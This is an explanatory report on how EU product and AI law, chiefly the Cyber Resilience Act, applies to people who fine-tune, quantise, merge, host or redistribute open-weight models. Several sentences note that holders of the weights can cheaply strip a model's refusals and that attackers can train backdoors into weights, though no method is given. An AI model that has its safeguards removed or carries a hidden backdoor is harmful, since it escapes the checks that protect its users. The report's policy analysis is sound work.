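# Regulatory obligations for people who redistribute and modify open-weight models

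## Who handles an open-weight model after its release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. After a developer publishes the weights, other people retrain the model, compress it, merge it with other models, repost it under a new name, run it for paying users or build it into products. Each of them may have their own legal duties. In the European Union, those duties come mainly from the AI Act, which covers AI models and the systems that use them, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. In the United States, the main issue is export control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology abroad. All three have special rules for openly shared material. Lawmakers designed several of these rules for ordinary software, so applying them to weights requires some knowledge of what people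 do to a model once they have it.

### What people do with downloaded weights

Weights are numbers, set during training, that a model uses to turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in tables (matrices), and a download contains those tables plus some small files that describe how to assemble them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that anyone who obtains the weights gets a working model without the cost of developing one. The download often leaves out the training data and much of the code, but the model still runs on the user's own machine with no connection to the developer.

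The user can also change the model. Full fine-tuning means continuing its training on new examples, such as legal opinions or customer letters. This may change every weight slightly, and it produces a new set of weights as large as the original. It takes far less computing than the first training run.

An adapter achieves something similar with a much smaller file. In the usual method, low-rank adaptation, the original matrix W stays fixed and the fine-tuner trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

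W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter for it made of two smaller matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, holds about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. Someone who publishes only an adapter does not distribute any of the original weights, but the adapter is useless without them.

Merging combines existing models. One technique averages the matching weights of two models with the same architecture, and another stacks layers from one model on layers from another. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) used the second technique, with a free tool named MergeKit, to join layers from a base model to layers from its instruction-following version without further training. It did this once with Meta's Llama 2 and once with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A merge of this kind produces a new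 model with almost no computing, which is a problem for any rule that measures a change by the computing used to make it.

Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. In the simplest form, a program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale s for each block, and replaces each weight w with the whole number q nearest to w/s. When the model runs, it uses s × q in place of w. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but little more than 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Quantisation changes nearly every number in the file and the model loses some accuracy, though the person doing it usually wants the model to behave exactly as before.

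Researchers call all these products derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by further training, quantising or merging another model's weights. Copying only the architecture or the code does not count. Re-uploading an unchanged copy, running the model for other people, and building it into a product are also common, but they would not count because they don't change the weights. The law may still attach duties to all three.

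### One model and the people along its path

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 language model on Hugging Face, the largest public site for storing and downloading model files. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's base model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, but the family still ran to five generations.

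Suppose a developer in Lisbon fine-tunes IBM's Granite on Portuguese insurance letters and publishes the new weights on Hugging Face. A volunteer whom the developer has never met makes 4-bit copies and posts them there too. An inference service, a business that runs models on its own machines and gives users the output, loads one of the copies and charges for each request. An insurer then connects its claims software to that service. Six parties have now handled the model, and they differ a good deal in what they know about it and how much they control it.

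| Actor | What they can know | What they can control |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer (IBM) | The training data, the method and the test results | The first release, its licence and its documentation |
| Fine-tuner (the Lisbon developer) | Their own data and changes; about the original, whatever IBM documented | The new weights, their name and the description posted with them |
| Volunteer who quantises | The compression settings; rarely the training data of either earlier stage | Which versions to post, and whether to carry over the licence and warnings |
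| Repository (Hugging Face) | The files, the uploader's account, the stated licence and parent, download counts | Whether the files stay on its own site |
| Inference service | Which file it runs, who its customers are and what traffic they send | Access, filters and logs; it can switch the model off for its own users |
| Integrating company (the insurer) | The purpose, the people affected and the errors they report | How the product uses the output, and whether to change models |

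The same person or company can have several of these roles. Alibaba develops Qwen and also sells access to it through its own cloud. Unsloth, a community account, redistributes models on a very large scale, posting quantised copies and versions ready for fine-tuning. The legal analysis therefore has to start from what someone did with a particular model.

People who redistribute or modify open-weight models often know very little about what they pass on. Hugging Face has a field in which an uploader can name the parent model, but *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models by their weights, describes the field as optional, unverified and frequently empty. It cites Horwitz and colleagues, who found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the site. In September 2024 the makers of Reflection-70B marketed the model as a breakthrough fine-tune, and their claims were discredited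 only after outsiders compared its weights with those of other models.

Documentation also becomes sparser as models are modified. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of the 1.86 million models they studied had no model card, the descriptive page that normally accompanies a release. Half of the existing cards had fewer than about 240 words, and a modified model's card tended to be shorter than that of the model it was based on. CSET observes that fine-tuners also often evaluate their models less rigorously than the original developers did. A legal duty to describe the training data is therefore easy for IBM to meet, harder for the Lisbon developer, and close to impossible for the volunteer unless the law limits it to the volunteer's own contribution.

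### Why nobody can recall a released model

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". If IBM deleted Granite from Hugging Face, for example, new downloads from that page would stop, but copies on other sites, company servers and private disks would keep working because running the weights doesn't require a connection to IBM.

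The provider of a closed model can correct a fault for all users at once, because they reach the model only through the provider's own service. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Existing fine-tunes and merges do not receive the correction unless someone rebuilds each of them from the new weights, and their creators may have stopped maintaining them years ago.

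Safeguards are hard to keep in place once a model's weights are public. Anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals at little cost, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for another purpose. Standard tests often miss the damage.

Licence terms offer only a partial remedy. A developer can forbid certain uses but has to find whoever breaks the terms before enforcing them. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used. The legal basis is also uncertain because open-source licences depend on copyright, and it is not settled law that copyright covers weights, according to RedMonk's industry analysis *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. Regulators face much the same limits. They cannot recall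 weights once they are released, so their rules have to bind identifiable people when they publish, host or sell them.

### Open-weight and open-source

"Open-weight" and "open-source" differ in meaning for legal purposes, although people often use them as synonyms. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. If the model is open-source, its licence also lets anyone use, change and pass it on for any purpose. For AI, "open-source" has come to cover disclosure as well. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) treats "open-weight" and "Open Source AI" as separate categories, and the Initiative's definition of "Open Source AI" asks for information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with that definition, and none supplies the data recipe it requires.

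Licences vary even within one company's products. RedMonk reports that Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but put commercial restrictions on the much larger version. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than Kimi K2. RedMonk does not count even K2 as open-source, although K2's licence used the name of the permissive MIT licence.

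The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both lighten certain duties for free and open-source releases. Each uses its own wording rather than simply adopting the Open Source Initiative's definition of Open Source AI, so a model can fall short of that definition and still qualify for an exemption. A model whose licence bars commercial use has a much weaker case for an exemption, even if it has been widely downloaded.

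Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to loosen when one model is derived from another, sometimes in conflict with the parent model's terms. For instance, they tend to change from Meta's Llama 3 licence to Apache 2.0. Uploaders fill in the licence field themselves, and entering "apache-2.0" does not remove Meta's conditions. If those conditions bind the people who receive the weights, redistributors and others who rely on the label to claim an exemption are taking a risk.

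### The scale of redistribution

Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), another paper on tracing the descent of models. Nobody knows exactly how many are derivatives, because many uploaders leave the parent field blank. Counts for Qwen, the most heavily reused family, vary by source. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. The number had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn report. Alibaba's own figure, reported in Rai (2026), *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, was already above 300,000 in August. A looser definition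 of "derivative" probably explains part of the gap.

Large companies also redistribute models. Most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantised copies or other adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which draws on Hugging Face's summer data. This dependence has become a political dispute in Washington. In the same data, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Any rule that applies to every uploader will therefore mostly affect people whose models hardly anyone uses.

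The few popular models get very heavy use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, open-weight models handled 31% of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The number of inference services on the platform grew from 78 to 131 over the year. Open-weight models are cheap, though, and closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens on a rival platform, Vercel's AI Gateway, was 56% in August.

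Neither platform covers the whole market, and neither records use of models that people run on their own hardware. Lambert (2026), who follows specialist inference services such as Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, calls every available measure of adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* Even so, it is clear enough that a large and growing share of AI use now passes through businesses that did not train the models they sell.

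### Four questions

To find out what any of these people owe under EU product and AI law, it helps to take four questions in order.

1. **Is this person supplying the model?** The Lisbon developer supplies one by publishing the new weights. Had the developer kept them on a private computer, nobody else would have received anything. The Cyber Resilience Act also has a separate role, the steward, for organisations that support open-source software without selling it.
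2. **Do they supply it commercially?** The inference service charges for each request and the volunteer asks for nothing. Many cases lie between those two, such as a free model that advertises a paid service.
3. **Have they changed the model enough to answer for it?** An unchanged copy, a 4-bit version, an adapter and a full fine-tune are different degrees of change, and for AI models the EU's guidance relies heavily on how much computing the change took.
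4. **Does an exemption apply?** The answer depends on the licence and on what the person has published, and an exemption may remove some duties while leaving others in force.

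## How the Cyber Resilience Act divided contributors, stewards and manufacturers

Anyone working out their obligations for a model has to start with their role in supplying it. EU lawmakers faced a similar question about roles in open-source software when they negotiated the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers "products with digital elements", broadly software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. EU product law puts most duties on the manufacturer, who is easy to identify for a router but much harder to identify for a program that forty people write in their spare time, a foundation hosts and a thousand companies build into their products. The negotiators had to decide who in that chain should be responsible for a security flaw.

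### The Commission's proposal of 2022

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Cyber Resilience Act on 15 September 2022. The proposal followed the usual pattern of EU product law. Whoever markets a product under their own name must assess its risks, document it, check it against the legal requirements and attach the CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that the product complies. Software makers would also have to keep fixing security flaws after the sale.

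The exemption for open-source software appeared only in recital 10. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts and authorities interpret the articles of an EU law but create no duties of their own. Recital 10 excluded free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Its examples of commercial activity included charging for the software, charging for technical support, running a platform through which the maker monetises other services, and using personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

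But few established projects run without money, and selling support is a common way to earn it. The word "developed" was also a problem because it could mean that code became commercial if some of its contributors wrote it during paid working hours.

### Why open-source projects objected

Suppose three volunteers maintain a small free library that unpacks compressed files, and one of them sells support to two companies to pay for the server. Under recital 10, the support fee could make the supply commercial. The volunteers would then be manufacturers and would have to write a risk assessment, complete a conformity assessment and provide years of security fixes, for every user and not only the two paying companies. The proposed maximum fine was €15 million or, for a business, 2.5% of worldwide turnover if higher.

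The recital did not mention donations, so it was unclear how the Act would treat a project that relied on regular donations from companies. It was also unclear how the Act would treat a project whose main developers worked for a chip maker.

The Eclipse Foundation, a Brussels non-profit that hosts several hundred projects, warned in January 2023 that it would have to do the compliance work for each of them. The Python Software Foundation, which publishes the Python language and runs the index from which programmers download other people's packages, raised concerns in April. It feared liability for products that contained Python code, although it earned nothing from those products, and asked lawmakers to place liability on whoever had made an agreement with the consumer.

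Also in April, Eclipse, the Open Source Initiative, the Document Foundation and other organisations signed an "Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act". They complained that the open-source community had too small a part in the drafting, although by their figure open-source software makes up more than 70% of the software in digital products in Europe.

The Python foundation also argued that holding every upstream developer liable would make software less secure. A volunteer who receives a demand for conformity papers can stop maintaining the code, which would leave the companies that use it with software that nobody fixes.

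### The case for duties upstream

The objectors' 70% figure also supports the Commission's case. If most of a product's code comes from open-source projects, a security law that ignores those projects leaves out most of the product. *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a commentary that criticizes the drafts on many points, accepts that most commercial products are mainly open-source code by line count, and that the security of that code therefore matters a great deal.

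Lawmakers had a recent example in Log4j, a free logging library that a few volunteers maintained at the Apache Software Foundation. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in it that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and many companies spent weeks finding out whether their products contained the library. No general EU law required the volunteers to secure Log4j or the companies to check it before they sold products that relied on it.

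A broad exemption would also have been easy to exploit. A company can publish its source code, give the program away and earn money from a paid service that depends on it. If openly licensed code were always exempt, that company would avoid duties that its competitors had to meet. The negotiators needed a rule that covered this company but not the three volunteers, even though both give away software under the same kind of licence.

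### What Parliament, the Council and the final deal changed

The European Parliament's industry committee and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted their positions on 19 July 2023. The committee wanted authorities to consider how a project was run as well as how it supplied its software. If no single company controlled the code, that would suggest the project was non-commercial. If the main contributors were company employees who could decide which changes to accept, the project would generally count as commercial. Recurring donations from companies could have the same effect. A volunteer project might therefore acquire legal duties because a company had assigned a skilled engineer to it, which was very close to what the foundations feared.

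The Council's text focused on the supply of software, giving more weight to whether the maker monetised it and less to who had paid for its development. The Council also wanted manufacturers to report exploited flaws to national incident response teams instead of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

On 30 November 2023, negotiators reached a deal that was much closer to the Council's approach to open source. Under recital 18 of the adopted Act, authorities should disregard how a project's development was funded when deciding whether it is commercial. Company money, company contributions and regular releases do not make a project commercial by themselves. Development by a non-profit is also not commercial, provided the organisation uses everything it earns after costs for non-profit purposes. The manufacturer's duties apply to open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially,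 and the Act has separate tests for that.

The two sides compromised on reporting by having manufacturers notify the national team and ENISA at the same time, through a single online platform. Manufacturers also received three years to prepare, rather than the two the Commission had proposed. The Commission's proposal required manufacturers to keep fixing flaws for at most five years. The final text made five years the normal minimum and allowed a shorter period only for products that people will use for less time.

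Open-source foundations would usually not be manufacturers, yet they ran the servers and release systems behind software that much of industry depends on. The deal made them "open-source software stewards", a role that was not in the Commission's proposal. *OSS and the CRA* (Bursell, 2025) describes about two years of lobbying before lawmakers recognised that open source needed its own treatment. In a message to a mailing list about compliance with the Act, Mattijsen (2025) quotes another participant, Johansson, as saying that foundations risked being seen as manufacturers, so lawmakers "invented" stewards to give them a role.

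Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, the Council approved it in October, and it entered into force on 10 December 2024. Mike Milinkovich, Eclipse's executive director, was broadly pleased, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Contributors and maintainers

The Act does not apply to individuals or companies that contribute source code to open-source products "that are not under their responsibility" (recital 18, last sentence). A bank whose staff send fixes to somebody else's database project has no obligations under the Act for that project, however many fixes they send.

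The word "responsibility" is difficult to interpret. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, has published a playbook for stewards that links responsibility to whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. Permission to change the code is not enough. This is sensible, because large projects give that permission to dozens of people who could not decide on a release alone.

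A maintainer who controls the releases is more than a contributor, but often has no obligations either. If the three volunteers give their library away and earn nothing from it, they are not supplying it commercially, so they have no manufacturer's duties. They cannot be stewards because only a legal person, such as a company, association or foundation, can be one. OSADL interprets the definition the same way in *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* Bursell tells developers unsure whether they are manufacturers or stewards that they may well be neither.

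Most open-source projects have no support from a company or foundation, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a news report by the German technology outlet heise. The Act therefore places no duty on anyone upstream for most of the open-source components in use.

### Stewards

A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically gives sustained support to the development of particular open-source software and keeps that software viable. The software must be "intended for commercial activities", for instance because companies build it into products they sell. Examples of support in Recital 19 include hosting the code or development tools, governing the project, and steering its development. Both charities and businesses can be stewards. A company that publishes and maintains a tool it needs, but earns nothing from it, may qualify.

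The software must also meet the Act's definition of open source, which requires openly shared source code as well as an open-source licence. OpenSSF concludes that a program does not meet this definition if only paying customers can see the code, whatever the licence lets them do with it.

An organisation has to check its role for each piece of software. According to OpenSSF, it can be the steward of a free community edition and the manufacturer of a paid edition of the same program. If it later starts to monetise the free edition, it becomes that edition's manufacturer from then on, but not for the versions it published earlier.

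Article 24 requires stewards to write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and covers how developers record, handle and fix vulnerabilities. Many projects already have most of this in a "security.md" file that explains how to report a flaw. Stewards must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products, and hand over the policy when an authority gives reasons for requesting it.

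The reporting duty depends on what the steward does. If its engineers help develop the software, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. If it runs the servers developers use to build the software, it must report severe security incidents that affect those servers. On OpenSSF's reading, a foundation that only handles governance, events and donations has nothing to report.

Authorities cannot fine a steward for any infringement of the Act, though they can order it to correct a breach. Because of a drafting mistake, the exemption in Article 64(10) originally covered only the fines in "paragraphs 3 to 9". This left out paragraph 2, which sets the highest fines and applies to breaches of the reporting rules in Article 14, some of which bind stewards. Read literally, the original text allowed a fine of up to €15 million for a small foundation that failed to report an exploited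 flaw. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) contains the correction to "paragraphs 2 to 9". The Council's lawyers classed the mistake as an obvious error in all language versions.

### Manufacturers and the components they use

A manufacturer develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The definition includes free products if the company supplies them commercially. A person who substantially modifies someone else's product and supplies it commercially can also take on a manufacturer's duties.

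| | Steward | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the software | Has a policy that encourages secure development | Must meet the Act's security requirements, based on a documented risk assessment |
| Proof | Shows the policy to an authority on a reasoned request | Technical documentation, conformity assessment, EU declaration and CE marking |
| Vulnerabilities | Sets out how developers should handle them | Must deal with them, normally for at least five years |
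| Exploited vulnerabilities | Reports them if it is involved in development | Reports all that it becomes aware of |
| Severe incidents | Reports those that hit the systems it provides for development | Reports all that affect the product's security |
| Highest fine | None | €15 million or, for a business, 2.5% of worldwide turnover if that is more |

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, including open-source components that nobody has supplied commercially. Recital 34 lists possible checks: looking for a CE marking, seeing whether the component receives regular security updates, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, or running their own security tests.

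A company that sells home routers might use the three volunteers' library to unpack software updates. It won't find a CE marking on the library, because the volunteers are not manufacturers, but it can still examine the update history, search the databases and test the code. If the company discovers a flaw, Article 13(6) requires it to tell the volunteers and to fix the flaw in its own routers. If it has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with them. The Commission's proposal had required the company only to report the flaw. The volunteers can ignore both the report and the fix, and the company would still be responsible for the library in its routers.

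This division seems fair. The router company chose the library, earns money from the product and knows what the product is for, whereas the volunteers may not know that the company exists. How much the division improves security will depend on how strictly authorities interpret "due diligence". Under Recital 34, manufacturers should carry out "one or more" of the listed checks, in proportion to the risk, so a quick look at the update history might be enough for a component that seems harmless. Many companies would have put Log4j, a logging tool, in that category before its critical vulnerability was disclosed in 2021.

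### Dates and fines

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Nearly everything else in the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Products that reached the market before then are exempt from the other requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that, but the reporting duty covers them too.

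Stewards do not have to report yet, according to OpenSSF. Article 14, which took effect in September 2026, refers to manufacturers. Stewards' duty to report comes from Article 24, which applies from December 2027. OpenSSF says the Commission and ENISA have confirmed this reading.

The Act sets three maximum fines, each a fixed sum or, for businesses, a share of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 2.5% for breaching the security requirements or the manufacturer's main duties, €10 million or 2% for breaching several other duties, including those of importers and distributors, and €5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. Authorities must take the offender's size into account, and they cannot fine micro and small manufacturers for missing the 24-hour deadline.

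### How stewards have prepared

Seven foundations, including Apache, Eclipse, Python and Rust, agreed to work on common standards for the Act. Eclipse then founded the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, whose members include Microsoft, Siemens, Red Hat and Bosch. The Eclipse Foundation (2026) recalls that many in the community still saw the Act as "an existential threat" at the start of 2025. A year later, the community was drafting policies and training courses.

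The working group released its white paper, *Open Source Software Stewards and CRA*, for comment in November 2025. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, explains that the group began by mapping every article that mentions stewards. The 25-page version 1.0 covers how stewards and projects can divide the work and gives examples of security policies and vulnerability handling. It is not legal advice, and it doesn't help organisations determine whether they are stewards, which the group leaves to a separate list of frequently asked questions.

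OpenSSF's playbook is more of a working manual, with a checklist on which a steward names its legal entity, the projects it supports, its security contact and the national team to which it would send reports. The longest part covers requests from authorities. OpenSSF thinks an authority may ask for the security policy, a description of the steward's role and evidence of any report the steward had to make, but not for CE documents, product risk assessments or a list of the software's components, because those are the manufacturer's responsibility. It advises stewards to answer what they can and redirect the rest. This reading follows fairly clearly from Article 24, but OpenSSF is an interested party and authorities have yet to apply the article.

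*Step 4*, part of a Linux Foundation guide for open-source projects, recommends giving regulators several contacts from at least two unaffiliated companies.

The Commission approved its own guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It runs to about 80 pages and includes a part on open-source software and stewards, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial overview. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow the guidance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* says the final version reflects industry requests, including one for a broader definition of open-source software.

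### Who is a steward, and who pays

Organisations still find it hard to tell whether they are stewards. In an exchange that Mattijsen quotes, Johansson sees a "grey area with multiple shades" between manufacturer, steward and project, and Mattijsen agrees. Cases from the Japanese open-source community in the OpenSSF playbook show how wide this area is. In one, a company outside Europe sells hardware, together with open-source software written for it, to a device maker also outside Europe, which then sells its product in the EU.

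OpenSSF's working group considers the device maker clearly a manufacturer. It says the hardware company "can be" a steward if it gives the software substantial support and could foresee serious use in the EU; otherwise the company is outside the Act. The Act's definition of a steward mentions neither "substantial" support nor foreseeable use, so the group had to supply these tests itself, and a national authority might choose others. The white paper also leaves open which country's authority is competent in complicated cases.

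Rybczynska objects that Article 24 presupposes a steward that imposes a security policy, when many projects write their own policies and look to the foundation for servers and coordination. An Apache-style foundation, which lets each project govern itself, may therefore have to document rules it has little power to enforce. Developers who are not manufacturers also have no obligation to fix anything, so a steward can comply fully with Article 24 while a known flaw stays in the code. Only the manufacturers downstream would then be in breach.

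Stewardship also covers only the steward's own projects. In the mailing-list thread *Open Source Software Stewards and CRA Whitepaper* (2025), one participant pointed to the dependencies of projects that organisations already host. A well-run project may rely on dozens of libraries that have no steward.

Thousands of manufacturers now have to investigate the same components, and many will send questionnaires to the people who maintain them. Article 25 could reduce this duplication. It lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations, so that one assessment of a component could serve every manufacturer that uses it. Recital 21 says that manufacturers, users and public administrations should be able to pay for an attestation, as well as the developers, but none of them has to. A router company that pays for an attestation of the unpacking library also helps its competitors, so each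 company has a reason to wait for another to pay.

Eclipse's working group planned to draft a proposal for these attestations in 2026. OpenSSF argues that stewards should never certify or attest compliance for downstream users, because that would shift responsibility from companies with revenue to non-profits without it. The objection is sound, but an attestation programme would then need independent assessors and funding from outside the stewards.

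Mattijsen expects that manufacturers will avoid, take over or drop projects that have no legal entity behind them. That may happen to minor components, but others are too deeply embedded to replace quickly. XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, depended for years on one volunteer, who publicly described it as an unpaid hobby project. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor inserted by a helper who had spent about two years gaining the volunteer's trust. Had the Act already applied, the companies that sold products containing XZ would have had to check and fix it, but not to pay for its upkeep.

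## When a published model counts as a commercial product in the EU

Lawmakers wrote the Cyber Resilience Act for devices and programs, so anyone who publishes a modified model must first settle whether weights count as software and whether weights have any source code to share. The usual questions about money and how much the publisher changed come after that. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets injured people claim compensation for defective products, raises much the same questions, but the answers sometimes differ.

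### Are weights software?

The Act defines software as the "computer code" in an electronic information system but does not define computer code. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) explains that the term can mean source code, which programmers write, or machine code, the binary instructions that a processor executes. Weights are neither, because nobody wrote them and no processor executes them. They are numbers that a separate program reads and combines with the user's input to calculate an answer.

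On a narrow reading, a file of weights is data, like the maps in a navigation app, and someone who publishes only the file has not supplied a product. The Act's official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), gives this reading some support. Recital 17 refers to "software and data" as separate things, and the definition of free and open-source software covers only software. Recital 102 of the AI Act, which the Commission's portal Interoperable Europe reproduces, refers to "software and data, including models", so lawmakers could name models when they wanted to include them.

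*The Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations for open source software*, by the law firm BCLP, allows a broader reading because it treats all code that lets someone give a computer orders as software. BCLP was writing about open-source programs, but its test could cover weights, because the same program can produce translations or insurance letters depending on which weights it loads. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights without changing the program, so a security law that ignored weights would have a serious gap.

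The position is clearer when someone supplies weights as part of a larger product. Under the draft guidance, software that a product needs to perform its functions is part of that product, even if the user downloads it separately, as with printer drivers. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a desktop assistant containing a model is selling a single product that includes the weights.

Bare uploads are harder to classify, and many contain some code as well as weights. Some include Python files that define the model's structure. The older pickle format stores weights together with instructions that Python executes on loading, whereas the newer safetensors format holds only the numbers and their labels. A literal reader could reach the strange conclusion that the same model is software in pickle format but data in safetensors.

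The Act also requires a product to have some data connection to a device or network, but this requirement is unlikely to exclude a model that is otherwise covered. Recital 9 includes products that connect through files or application programming interfaces, and programs use both to work with models.

The Commission's final guidance of 27 July 2026, C(2026) 5252, does not appear to settle whether weights are software. Neither Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's detailed summary, nor Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a risk consultancy's briefing, reports anything about models or weights. Both mention that the Commission may later publish guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act. The March draft's chapters on source code and open-source software did not discuss models either.

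According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the final guidance is also not fully in effect and is expected to be formally adopted once all the language versions are ready. Thomas Murray regards the text as settled. Either way, a business that earns money from a model would take a considerable risk by relying on the narrow reading.

### What counts as the source code of a model

If weights are software, the publisher will want them to qualify as free and open-source software. For this, the Act requires both an open-source licence and source code that is "openly shared". According to Orrick, "openly shared" means publicly available under the final guidance, whether "upstream" or "downstream".

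A publisher can comply with an open-source licence and still fail the second condition. Meshed Insights' *The CRA’s Impetus To Openness* (2025) points out that the GPL, a well-known open-source licence, entitles people who receive a program to ask for its source code but does not require anyone to make the code public.

It is not obvious what counts as a model's source code. One view compares training to compiling, since training turns code and data into weights much as a compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. On this view, the source is the training code, perhaps with the data. Most open-weight models would then fail the definition of open-source software, because a weights-only release withholds the source.

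The purpose of the source-code condition supports the opposite conclusion. The European Commission's draft says people need source code because, in practice, they cannot modify or meaningfully reuse software without it. But people fine-tune, merge and quantise models every day by working from the weights, without having seen the training code. This argument is weaker for someone who wants to find out what a model was trained on or to rebuild it, since the weights help little with either.

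One could also apply the condition only to the program files in a release and treat the weights as accompanying data. A model with openly licensed loading code would then qualify no matter what its developer withheld about the training.

The comparison with compiling fits the wording best, but the argument from purpose gives the more sensible result. Publishers would be worst off if a court interpreted "software" broadly and "source code" strictly, because the Act would then cover weights but most releases could not use its open-source rules. A court could reach that outcome by reading each definition literally.

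This would make little difference to a hobbyist who posts a model and asks for nothing in return, because that is not commercial activity under the Act's general rule. It would matter more to a company, because Recital 18 treats unmonetised software as non-commercial only if it is free and open-source. For other software, the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product law, treats even free supply as commercial if it happens in a business-related context, depending on how regularly the supplier does it and with what intentions. A company that gives away a new set of weights every month to attract customers might therefore be the manufacturer of each one. It could not be a steward instead, because that role also exists only for open-source software.

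Fine-tuners can reduce the risk by publishing their own training script, settings and a description of their data, though they can't publish what the original developer kept private. They should also check how people get access. Hugging Face lets publishers "gate" a model, so that users have to share contact details or wait for approval before downloading it. The draft guidance excludes source code available only "on a restricted or conditional basis", which may well include gated models.

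### The tests of commercial activity

Once a release qualifies as open-source, its publisher has a manufacturer's duties only if they supply it commercially. The examples below are from the March draft of the guidance, and the final version covers the same topics.

A publisher who charges for a model, or for some of its features, is its manufacturer. A free edition counts as a separate product even if it is almost identical to the paid one. According to Orrick, a company that offers both has a steward's duties for the free edition, while an individual who offers both has no duties for it.

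**Support.** Selling optional help with a free model does not by itself make the model commercial. The draft gives the example of a free command-line tool whose publisher offers separate training. It contrasts this with an operating system that has a paid version that includes technical assistance, which is commercial. Under the draft, individuals can even bundle support with access to the software, as long as the price only covers their costs, including "reasonable living expenses". Recital 15 of the Act mentions only "actual costs", so an authority might not accept a full-time income as a cost.

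**Selling something else through the software.** In one example, a free VPN app lets users pay for extra servers, which makes the app itself commercial. A free desktop assistant that runs a small model locally and offers a larger one by subscription would be in much the same position. It is less clear whether free weights are commercial if the company that publishes them mentions its paid online service on the model card. Nobody buys anything through the weights, and the draft treats a company as a steward when it gives away a library that it also uses in its own paid products. But recital 15 refers broadly to "an intention to monetise", and an authority could argue that the free model is advertising for the paid service.

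**Personal data.** Software is commercial if users must let the publisher process their personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Weights on a user's own computer do not send anything back to the publisher, so with models this is more likely to happen on the download page. If a publisher requires an email address to download a model and then uses the address for marketing, the model probably counts as commercial even if it is free.

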